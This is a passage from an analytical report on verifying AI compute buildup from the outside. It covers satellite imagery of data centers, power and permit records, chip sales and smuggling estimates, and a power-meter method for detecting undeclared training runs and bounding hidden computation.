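Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month lag between sale and use, to infer that Horinger had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs at about 0.76 of an H100. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million, so Horinger has roughly 7% as much compute, or about 13% at the top of the interval.

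Cottier and Bye used Huawei's documentation to infer what the servers were for, since the images did not show this. The documentation indicates that the campus has "hypernode" servers designed mainly for training large models and for inference. They concluded that a large part of the campus probably specializes in AI, but expected its users and applications to be varied. The documents are good evidence against ordinary web hosting or storage. They are much weaker evidence for distinguishing commercial service from frontier development, since the same servers are meant for both, and they provide almost no evidence about whether any user has a dangerous project.

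### Checking what companies say

Images also help test a builder's public statements. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study from the Federation of American Scientists (a US policy research group), compares images of two sites with announcements, permits and utility documents. A trained image analyst who had also worked on Epoch's database did the study, using mostly free or published images.

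One site was a 100 MW data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024 to November 2025 confirmed the company's statement that it had broken ground by October 15, 2024, but did not support its claim, in a press release of April 21, 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken on April 3 showed that the builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only around August. The study allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." Khazna had first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it was giving December 2026 for an "initial project phase," which fitted the images much better.

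The other site was the original Colossus in Memphis, built by xAI, now part of SpaceX. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. The federation calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

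The study doesn't estimate how often announcements are wrong, and two well-documented sites would be too few to do so. It shows that outsiders can catch a false or premature claim within months. A builder's record of such claims should affect how much weight observers give its next one. But neither discrepancy reveals anything unusual about what the chips are for, because both have ordinary explanations. A company gains from sounding ahead of schedule, and a company short of grid power gains from installing turbines before the paperwork is done.

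### Power as evidence

Builders have to arrange electricity early, so power documents can reveal a planned data center and its scale well before there is much to photograph. In July 2024, the Memphis utility published an annotated image of the Colossus site that marked a future 150 MW substation. When a later image showed another substation of about the same size, the federation's analyst inferred another 150 MW. The utility's statement that xAI had requested 300 MW in total supported this inference.

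A data center's power source can be evidence of haste. Stargate is a $500 billion program of data centers for OpenAI, with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank as partners. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), at least three of its seven US sites will burn natural gas on site to avoid long waits for a grid connection, probably at a higher cost.

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the industry, traces the permit files for the Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The developers split the site's gas supply into two power plants. Each application requested a limit on nitrogen oxides just under the 250 tons a year at which stricter rules apply. One listed 34 turbines of two makes, "depending on availability for purchase." State officials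 doubted that the limits were enforceable, and in April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells instead. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, which also ran into trouble, and Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029.

A builder that pays extra to open a data center sooner thinks time is valuable. This would fit a race to build the first superintelligence, but it would fit equally well if the builder had customers waiting or feared losing them to a competitor. Haste would be stronger evidence of such a race if the builder had no customers and no commercial rivals.

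A company that agrees to buy a nuclear reactor's output for decades, perhaps from a reactor still unbuilt, evidently expects to need a great deal of electricity far into the future. But such a deal is weak evidence that the company is in a rush, since new reactors take years to build, and the company may not know what its computers will be doing by then.

Grid-connection requests are the earliest sign of a planned data center and the least reliable. *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests and no idea how many are real* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts total requests across the United States at more than 700 GW. The highest demand the Texas grid has ever met is about 85 GW. Of the 410 GW in the Texas queue in April 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 GW as "phantom" demand.

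The totals for power requested from utilities are so large because applying costs little and a place in the queue can be valuable. Developers and landowners announce projects before they have financing, equipment or a finished grid study. A developer can also apply to several utilities for one data center and build it wherever power becomes available first, so anyone adding up the requests will count the same data center several times.

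Regulators have started to make requests more expensive. A Texas law requires applicants to document that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, and accept cuts in their power supply under certain conditions. Speculative filings there have begun to slow, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that special tariffs and other measures against speculative projects are also taking shape elsewhere.

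These rules help outside observers as well as utilities, but the fee alone does little to screen out speculative projects. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a $100,000 fee won't deter anyone with a real project, and many speculators will pay it too. Control of the land and firm orders for equipment are better signs that a builder means to go ahead.

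### Announced and built capacity

PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* cites an April 16, 2026 Financial Times report that almost 40% of US data-center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. The figure came from SynMax, a company that looks for milestones such as land clearing and foundation work in satellite images and checks them against permits, public statements and interviews.

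Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes two of the sites, both in Texas and both for OpenAI. In Shackelford County, ten buildings totaling 1.4 GW were due in the second half of 2026. In early April, only six plots were clear, and only one showed signs of building work. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At the 1.2 GW site in Milam County, only one building was under construction. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank's energy company all said their projects were on schedule.

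Part of this dispute may be about what "on schedule" means. In the same month, Epoch AI found roofing under way on the first Shackelford building, which the site's developer had promised for late 2026. Epoch projected that the whole campus would not be complete until the end of 2028. "Delivery" can also mean handing the tenant an empty building, months before the chips are running. Reported sizes for the site also differ, because Epoch's 2 GW figure is total facility power, while the 1.4 GW figure is IT power.

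The seven Stargate sites had more than 9 GW of planned capacity in April 2026, of which about 0.6 GW was operating. An observer who treated the announced capacity as a measure of OpenAI's compute would have overestimated it by a factor of about 15. Work had begun at every site, so the gap does not show that OpenAI was bluffing.

Other surveys show a similar gap, though their interpretations differ. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports the research firm Sightline Climate's estimate that up to 11 GW of capacity due worldwide in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* cites figures from the data company GlobalData showing that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached the construction stage. GlobalData considered only 31 of those 526 highly likely to reach it.

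Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis object that figures like Sightline's count wild promises as real plans. One developer announced a 5 GW campus in Texas, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but its website had little more than a contact button and satellite images showed no construction. SemiAnalysis had never counted such projects. Its forecast of what the biggest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. SemiAnalysis has an interest in making this argument because it sells a competing forecast, but the argument is sound. If most announcements were never serious, a high failure rate among them reveals little about the serious ones.

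Data-center projects that companies intend to finish can still fail because of local opposition or shortages of electricians, pipe fitters and turbines. Fortune (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 US projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. A canceled site is therefore poor evidence that a company has given up on frontier AI. Announcements are also poor evidence of the compute a company will have. At Abilene, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand to 2.1 GW and chose to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took up an adjacent 900 MW project with the same builder. Overhead imagery alone would have shown construction continuing, but might not have shown that the customer had changed.

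### What the measurements miss

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The researchers know that some of the rest is in sites below 100 MW, which are easy to miss individually but could together hold a lot of compute. Some larger buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious cooling fans outside, though one such data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. These gaps arise without anyone trying to hide a site, and a builder that did try would presumably be harder to detect.

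Coverage is especially uncertain in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) that published estimates of the country's total data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count for SemiAnalysis covers more than 1,000 facilities and totals over 24 GW, including data centers that do no AI work.

Satellites are better at tracking known sites than finding unknown ones, and better at tracking construction than operation. Thermal cameras can help show whether a site is operating. SynMax flew a drone over a New Jersey building with a reported startup date of October 2025 and found the rooftop cooling units installed but uniformly cold, so the building was not yet running. A heat image can show that computers are working, but identifying the type of work requires more detailed readings of their power use.

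The user of a site is often harder to establish than its size. AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and the arrangement for a particular building is often secret. Epoch AI names at least one user for 71 of its 96 sites and labels each identification confident, likely or speculative. It lists Google DeepMind as only a speculative user of the Omaha campus with the two empty plots. Since users can be uncertain even at a known site in Nebraska, an observer needs to be very cautious about claims that depend on who is using a building in Inner Mongolia.

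An unusually large site does not stay unusual for long. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. An observer who decided in mid-2024 that any site above 500 MW must be a bid for superintelligence would now have to count four sites as such bids, all owned by companies that sell AI or cloud services.

### Building at home or abroad

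Most of the sites in Epoch's database are in the United States, partly because the project began there. The fifth-largest by power, at 473 MW, is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. A company may build abroad because electricity is available sooner, permits come faster, local investors are paying, or its customers are there. It may also want access to chips that export controls keep out of its own country.

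A builder that puts its machines in another country gives the host government some power over them, because the host can inspect the site, cut off its electricity or seize it. Someone planning a dangerous project would probably want to avoid this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of data centers for dangerous projects would be in the builder's own country, compared with 70% of other data centers. An observer who thinks a site has a 10% chance of being for a dangerous project should raise that to 12.5% on learning that the site is in the builder's own country, or lower it to 3.6% on learning that it is abroad. Building at home is therefore only slight evidence of a dangerous project, and building abroad is moderately reassuring, at least about that site. It is less reassuring about the owner, who could serve customers from the foreign data center and keep sensitive work at home. It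 is also less reassuring if the host is a close ally that might share in the project.

A remote domestic site is also a weak warning sign. Huawei has a commercial reason to build in Inner Mongolia, where energy is abundant, even though the region may look like a good place to hide something.

A foreign-supplied data center can let its host gain capacity without alarming others. The United Arab Emirates depends on American permission to import advanced chips, which the US Commerce Department granted in November 2025. Such dependence can reassure rivals, much as in Volpe's nuclear cases, as long as the supplier can still withhold something the host needs, such as the next generation of chips. Chips already installed will keep working if relations worsen.

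## Chip purchases and stockpiles

The chip counts for Omaha and Horinger were estimated from the buildings. An observer can also start with the companies that sell the chips and work out who bought them. This can identify chips not linked to any known building, including any the buyer has stored.

### Company holdings

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI combines that revenue with estimated prices for each chip type to work out how many chips Nvidia sold. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 7 million chips of its two main generations by October 2025.

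Working out who bought the chips is harder. Nvidia says its five largest customers provide a little over half of its data-center revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI takes the split from financial analysts and checks it against the companies' reported capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share of the revenue at about 11%. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending. That seemed wrong for a company expanding so fast in AI, so Epoch raised the figure to 13%. It puts Microsoft at 21%, and Amazon and Google at about 9% each.

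According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute and relies heavily on its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that an error in the estimate of Nvidia's total sales would move every buyer's figure in the same direction. The ranking of companies can therefore be more reliable than the individual numbers.

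OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they barely appear in lists of chip buyers, even though they are two of the companies whose plans people most want to know. A May 2026 article, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide.

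The same article assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold, which would mean that only 16 million were in use. The other 4 million, a fifth of all the AI compute ever sold, would have been in transit to a data center or waiting to be installed. Sales are growing so fast that a large share of the world's chips is always new. An observer who finds that a company has many idle chips should first check whether this ordinary delay could account for them.

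The totals also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

### China's holdings

Customs records are more useful for countries. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing, so trade records can show where most of them go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18%, because many of its chips are less powerful.

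China's own production adds little so far. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that Huawei's output is 1% to 2% of American output.

Customs records miss chips that smugglers hide. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 AI servers, worth $13 million, declared as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of how many have reached China anyway.

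Epoch estimates that 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025. It starts from indictments and news investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains, including some that seem to be missing from the data centers of the company that imported them. Some of the allegations may be false, and many cases have presumably never come to light. Epoch guesses that investigators detect about 25% of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. If every allegation were true, that range would imply a total of 375,000 to 3 million H100-equivalents. The 530,000 figure also discounts for false allegations and chips that never reached China.

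The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. It builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the stock that sellers reported implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS itself calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch's version of the method puts smuggling through 2025 at 700,000.

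The combined figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the compute in China. The interval is narrower than that of either estimate because Epoch averaged the two. Averaging reduces error if the estimates' errors are unrelated, but both estimates rely on investigative journalism and could be wrong in the same direction.

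Customs records and smuggling estimates don't include the compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, a US rule issued in November 2026 closed the loophole that had allowed these rentals. Rhodium projects that the United States will have 12 times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese companies can use if Washington enforces its controls strictly, and about 6 or 7 times as much if it doesn't.

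### What smuggling shows

Smuggling shows that a buyer badly wants the chips, but it is much weaker evidence of why, because the US controls apply to almost every buyer in China. A Chinese cloud company that wants the best chips for ordinary customers also has to smuggle them, and selling the chips inside China is legal. One broker told reporters about a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances.

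It is easier to tell whether a particular buyer is a front. US prosecutors have charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company that had nowhere to store or use so many. An honest buyer might order more than it can install this month, but it would rarely order far more than it could store. This strongly suggests that the company was passing the servers on, though it does not identify the final user.

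Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is a less clear case. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 might be in China, but some might have been in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not check, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred.

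### Reasons to buy early

A buyer might want chips well before it needs them for several reasons, and each should leave other traces.

| Reason for buying early | What else an observer should see |
|---|---|
| Expected export controls | Orders bunch up before the rule takes effect and drop afterward. The buyer chooses chips that the rule would cover, and may store them. |
| Long delivery times | The buyer has a data center under construction and a power connection on the way. It installs the chips soon after they arrive. |
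| Scarce memory | Competitors buy early too, and prices rise. The buyer also signs long contracts for memory. |
| Resale or rental | A reseller has brokers or listings, and the chips leave its hands. A rental company installs them and looks for customers. |
| A large training run | The buyer orders many chips of one type, with fast networking to connect them and enough power to run them together. |

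Malaysia's imports in early 2025 show how hard it can be to separate the reasons for buying chips. In March, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were 366% higher than a year earlier, according to APH Networks' *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports another record in April. A US rule limiting chip exports to most countries was due to take effect in May, which gave buyers a reason to hurry, though the US government dropped it just before then. Companies were also building data centers in Malaysia, and smugglers were using the country as a route to China.

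If smuggling explains part of the surge, China might record chip imports from Malaysia that Malaysia didn't record as exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Two countries' trade figures often differ for ordinary reasons, but this $3.2 billion gap is large. Still, it can't explain most of the surge, because Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of AI chips and similar processors in the first four months of 2025 alone, about twice the gap for both years.

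Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center full of recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. An owner that kept those chips in a warehouse for six months would give up about $1.2 billion in revenue, and the chips would lose value as newer ones came out. If the owner has a powered building standing empty, storing the chips suggests that it values something more than that revenue. If the building isn't ready, the storage probably shows only that construction is late. Companies normally have chips delivered last to avoid storing them, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer contracts could fix delivery dates in advance and leave chips waiting for power. Stockpiles would then be more common and less suspicious.

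Scarce parts give buyers another ordinary reason to stockpile chips. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, as well as advanced manufacturing and packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under growing strain as spending on AI chips climbs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that expects to need chips next year and fears a memory shortage would be sensible to secure those chips now.

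A chip shortage can make a stockpile much weaker evidence of a dangerous project. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of builders with dangerous projects and 5% of other builders would normally keep a large stockpile. Finding one would raise the probability that a builder has a dangerous project from 10% to 40%. If the shortage raises those rates to 50% and 40%, finding a stockpile raises the probability only to 12%. A rival government that ignored the shortage could easily mistake prudent buying for a race.

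### Records that name the buyer

Governments and universities often publish procurement records, which can name a user or even a purpose. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices, and checked a sample of the extracted data by hand.

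The contracts went to 1,560 organizations. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two. State-owned defense companies and research institutions with military ties took 11 of the top 15 places on the list. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of these were founded after 2010. Many advertised technology for both civilian and military customers. An observer who watched only the traditional defense companies would miss much of the military's AI supply.

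The 2,090 notices that gave a value add up to only $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. At Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 14 MW of data center capacity, and much of the money was spent on other things, such as autonomous vehicles and logistics systems. The notices are good evidence that the Chinese military is buying AI from civilian companies, but not that it is funding the country's large data centers. However, McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified contracts and do not claim that their sample is representative.

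Records can also identify individual chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers bundled the chips into much larger contracts. Most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defense industry, which is a reason to examine them more closely, but universities with such ties also do plenty of civilian research.

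Even 56 chips could be enough to matter. In December 2026, CNBC reported on an AI model for reading satellite images that Chinese developers had trained with only 16 Nvidia A800s, which were designed for the Chinese market. The developers (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *CGEarthEye*) mostly work for Chang Guang, which operates the Jilin-1 satellites. Training took 150 days. The 16 chips have about as much computing power as five H100s, while Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million.

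Yi and colleagues list national security surveillance, farming, environmental monitoring and city planning among the satellites' uses. CNBC linked the model to a satellite that Iran reportedly used to watch US bases, but The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) notes that the available records do not show that Iran used the model. The project was too small for any estimate of national chip stocks to reveal. Outsiders know what hardware it used because the developers published the details.

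### Iraq's aluminum tubes

A large purchase can look alarming but have an ordinary explanation. In 2001, US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Its reasons were that the alloy was strong enough, the specifications seemed too exacting for most other uses, and Saddam Hussein had reportedly taken a personal interest. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the US agencies' joint assessment, gave this as the majority view and cited the tubes as important evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program.

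The rival explanation was artillery rockets. Iraq already made a rocket with the same 81-millimeter diameter as the tubes, and had used the same alloy for it before. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge experts, judged that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and probably meant for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and pointed out that Iraq wanted a very large number of tubes and had made unusually little effort to hide the purchase. UN sanctions prohibited Iraq from importing such tubes even for rockets, so the illegality of the purchase did not favor either explanation.

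Much of the majority's case showed that Iraq could, with difficulty, have made centrifuges from the tubes. The analysts needed to compare how well the tubes suited centrifuges and rockets, and they suited rockets better. The Energy Department disagreed with the majority about the tubes but agreed, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from both judgments.

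In March 2003, international inspectors told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent afterward to look for weapons, reported in 2004 that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes and that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons program.

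## Telling what a data center is used for

A data center's size doesn't show what its chips are doing, and their use is better evidence of the owner's aims than size is. For example, 100,000 chips all training one new model would be better evidence of frontier development than a million chips answering customers' questions, which would fit commercial service. Inspectors could eventually go and see whether Iraq had made its tubes into rockets or centrifuges, but AI chips can switch between jobs in minutes and leave no physical product behind.

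### How training, experiments and inference differ

| | Networking | Timing | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large training run** | Very fast links across the whole cluster | Day and night, for weeks or months | Rises and falls about once a second, with all the chips in step |
| **Research experiments** | Fast links within each group of chips | Many smaller runs that start and stop | Several weaker rhythms at once |
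| **Inference** | Fast links only among the chips that share a copy of the model | Follows customers' demand | Fluctuates without a steady rhythm |

The once-a-second rhythm comes from how developers split a large training run across many chips. Each chip calculates how the model should change based on its share of the data. The chips then pool their results, update the model and start the next step together. They draw a lot of power while calculating and less while communicating. Inference has no such cycle because the software keeps adding new requests and dropping finished ones.

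These are only tendencies. A cluster with networking fast enough for training can also serve customers, and a company can run inference overnight on a huge batch of documents with no customer waiting.

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference even harder to tell apart. After training a model to predict text (pretraining), a developer has it attempt many problems, scores the attempts with software, and adjusts the model to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, but its purpose is to train a better model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for companies to account for their compute. It classes these attempts as internal inference, and separately classifies work by whether it makes models more capable. It has another category for customer requests that a company later trains on, where the same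 computation serves a customer and produces training data.

Reinforcement learning has become a more important part of training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when leading developers were turning to reinforcement learning. An observer who looked only for the pattern of conventional training might miss much of the work that goes into a new model.

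### Detecting training with a power meter

Satellite images, permits and thermal cameras can show how big a site is and whether it is running, but they can't distinguish between these kinds of work. The networking is indoors, satellite images come days apart, and hourly electricity readings average out anything that happens once a second. Purchase records might list very fast networking, but that would show only that the owner could train a large model there.

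To detect the rhythm, an inspector needs a faster meter on a declared site's power supply, and in practice the operator has to agree to it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how an inspector could use such a meter without otherwise trusting the operator. The inspector owns the meter, chooses its settings and protects it against tampering. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate drops to 33%, because the readings are too far apart to follow a cycle that lasts about a second.

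Probes closer to the chips can also identify workloads accurately. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. But an inspector is unlikely to get access to thousands of circuit boards, so the team focused on a meter for a whole facility.

The researchers had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated its power draw. The simulated training run completes 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second. Calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each step, and power drops by about 30% while the chips communicate. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose, has slower steps and deeper drops. Inference appears as irregular noise, with brief pulses when the model reads new prompts. In every simulated facility, small training runs use 5% of the power and fine-tuning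 uses another 5%. The remaining 90% goes either to the operator's declared inference or to one large undeclared training run.

The training rhythm drifts, which makes it harder to detect. One overheating chip can slow every step for hours, because the others have to wait for it. The detector therefore splits a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then finds the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

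score = average over frames of (how far the signal stands out at the chosen frequency − penalty for moving from the previous frame's frequency)

The technique, called Viterbi tracking, comes from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. A real training rhythm changes gradually, so a path can follow it with little penalty, while the peaks in inference jump at random, so even the best path scores poorly. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of simulated recordings without the large training run would trigger a false alarm.

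When operators did not disguise their training runs, the detector caught every run with moderate drift and 96% of those with the largest drift. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. Operators could sometimes avoid detection by disguising a run, but the detector still flagged at least 87% of disguised runs within a day, and the most effective disguises required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. These compute figures come from experiments on a tiny language model trained on one chip, so they may be quite different for a frontier model.

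A detection rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 1% give a likelihood ratio of 96. An inspector who put the chance of a large undeclared training run at 10% would raise it to 91% after one alarm. That is very strong for evidence about AI buildup, but the 1% false-alarm rate covers only the inference workloads in the simulation. Other loads can have a similar rhythm, including inference in large batches, some non-AI software and the chips' own power management. If, to use an invented figure, one innocent site in ten had such a load and it always set off the alarm, the ratio would fall to about 9 and the probability would rise only to 49%. Before relying on an alarm, the inspector would have to learn the ordinary rhythms of each site, which also requires access.

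### Limiting how much computation could be hidden

An agreement might allow small training runs and forbid large ones. The inspector would then need to know how many operations the chips had performed, as well as whether they were training. Energy use seems a natural guide, since every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how good a guide it is. They split the energy E that a site uses over some period into three parts:

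E = (r_D × C_D) + (r_H × C_H) + E₀

C_D is the number of operations the operator declares, and r_D is the average energy each one takes. C_H and r_H are the same quantities for hidden operations, and E₀ is overhead such as cooling and the power idle chips draw. The inspector reads E from the meter and is assumed to have some other way of confirming C_D. The other terms are uncertain. The energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, the number format and even the values the chip is multiplying.

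The inspector can object only if E is higher than the declared work could possibly have needed. The most hidden work that could go unnoticed is therefore:

largest C_H = [(highest r_D − lowest r_D) × C_D + (highest E₀ − lowest E₀)] / lowest r_H

The hidden work also has to fit in the time that the declared work leaves free.

Suppose a site can do 100 units of computation in a week and declares 50. Each declared unit takes between 0.8 and 1.2 megawatt-hours (MWh), overhead takes between 20 and 30 MWh, and a hidden unit takes at least 0.8 MWh. An honest operator would therefore use between 60 and 90 MWh. If the meter shows 90 MWh, the declared work and overhead could have used the maximum. They could also have used only 60 MWh, leaving 30 MWh for up to 37.5 hidden units.

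If the inspector reruns the declared work and finds that it takes between 0.95 and 1.05 MWh per unit, the most that could be hidden falls to about 19 units. Two-thirds of that comes from uncertainty about the overhead, which rerunning the work does not reduce.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, an operator could hide work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform more operations per second in some number formats than in others. This worst case combines extremes that may never occur together, but the team found that an operator could actually hide at least 0.41 of capacity. The limit falls to 0.059 if the operator accepts the tightest restrictions the team considered and the inspector can rerun the declared work.

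A trusted meter is much better at detecting a large training run than at measuring its size. The inspector needs the operator's cooperation to get a useful bound on that size.

### From a cluster to a capable model

Without a meter, outsiders usually estimate a model's training compute from the cluster that they think produced it:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × training time

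Each of these can be wrong, and the errors multiply. The 100 MW site in the earlier chip-counting example held the equivalent of 144,000 H100s, or as few as 103,000 if the power estimate was off. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. An outsider who assumes that the whole site trained one model for 90 days at 40% of peak speed would estimate 4.5 × 10^26 operations. Several individually plausible errors could make that estimate 11 times too high. If the true count was 103,000, and half of them trained the model for 30 days at 30% of peak speed, the total was 4 × 10^25 operations.

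Public estimates of the compute used to train frontier models have typically been too high, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. A US executive order once required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a threshold meant to catch frontier models, but some of them would have fallen below it.

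Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs. A company might have reasons to understate its training compute, but avoiding regulation seems a less likely one here. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic also wants regulators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and that co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The figure also appears to cover all of training, since Anthropic clarified that it includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

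At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in less than three days. Huawei's much smaller Horinger campus would need about five weeks, if its chips could work together on one model. A developer therefore does not need the largest cluster to train a model on this scale, though having the chips would not give it Anthropic's methods. The energy limits also look less reassuring, because even 5.9% of Colossus 2's capacity would amount to 10^26 operations in under three weeks, though the detector for training rhythms might still raise an alarm.

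Even if outsiders knew exactly how much compute was used to train a model, they would still be uncertain about its capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Two developers with equal compute but different software will therefore get different models, and outsiders can see very little of the software.

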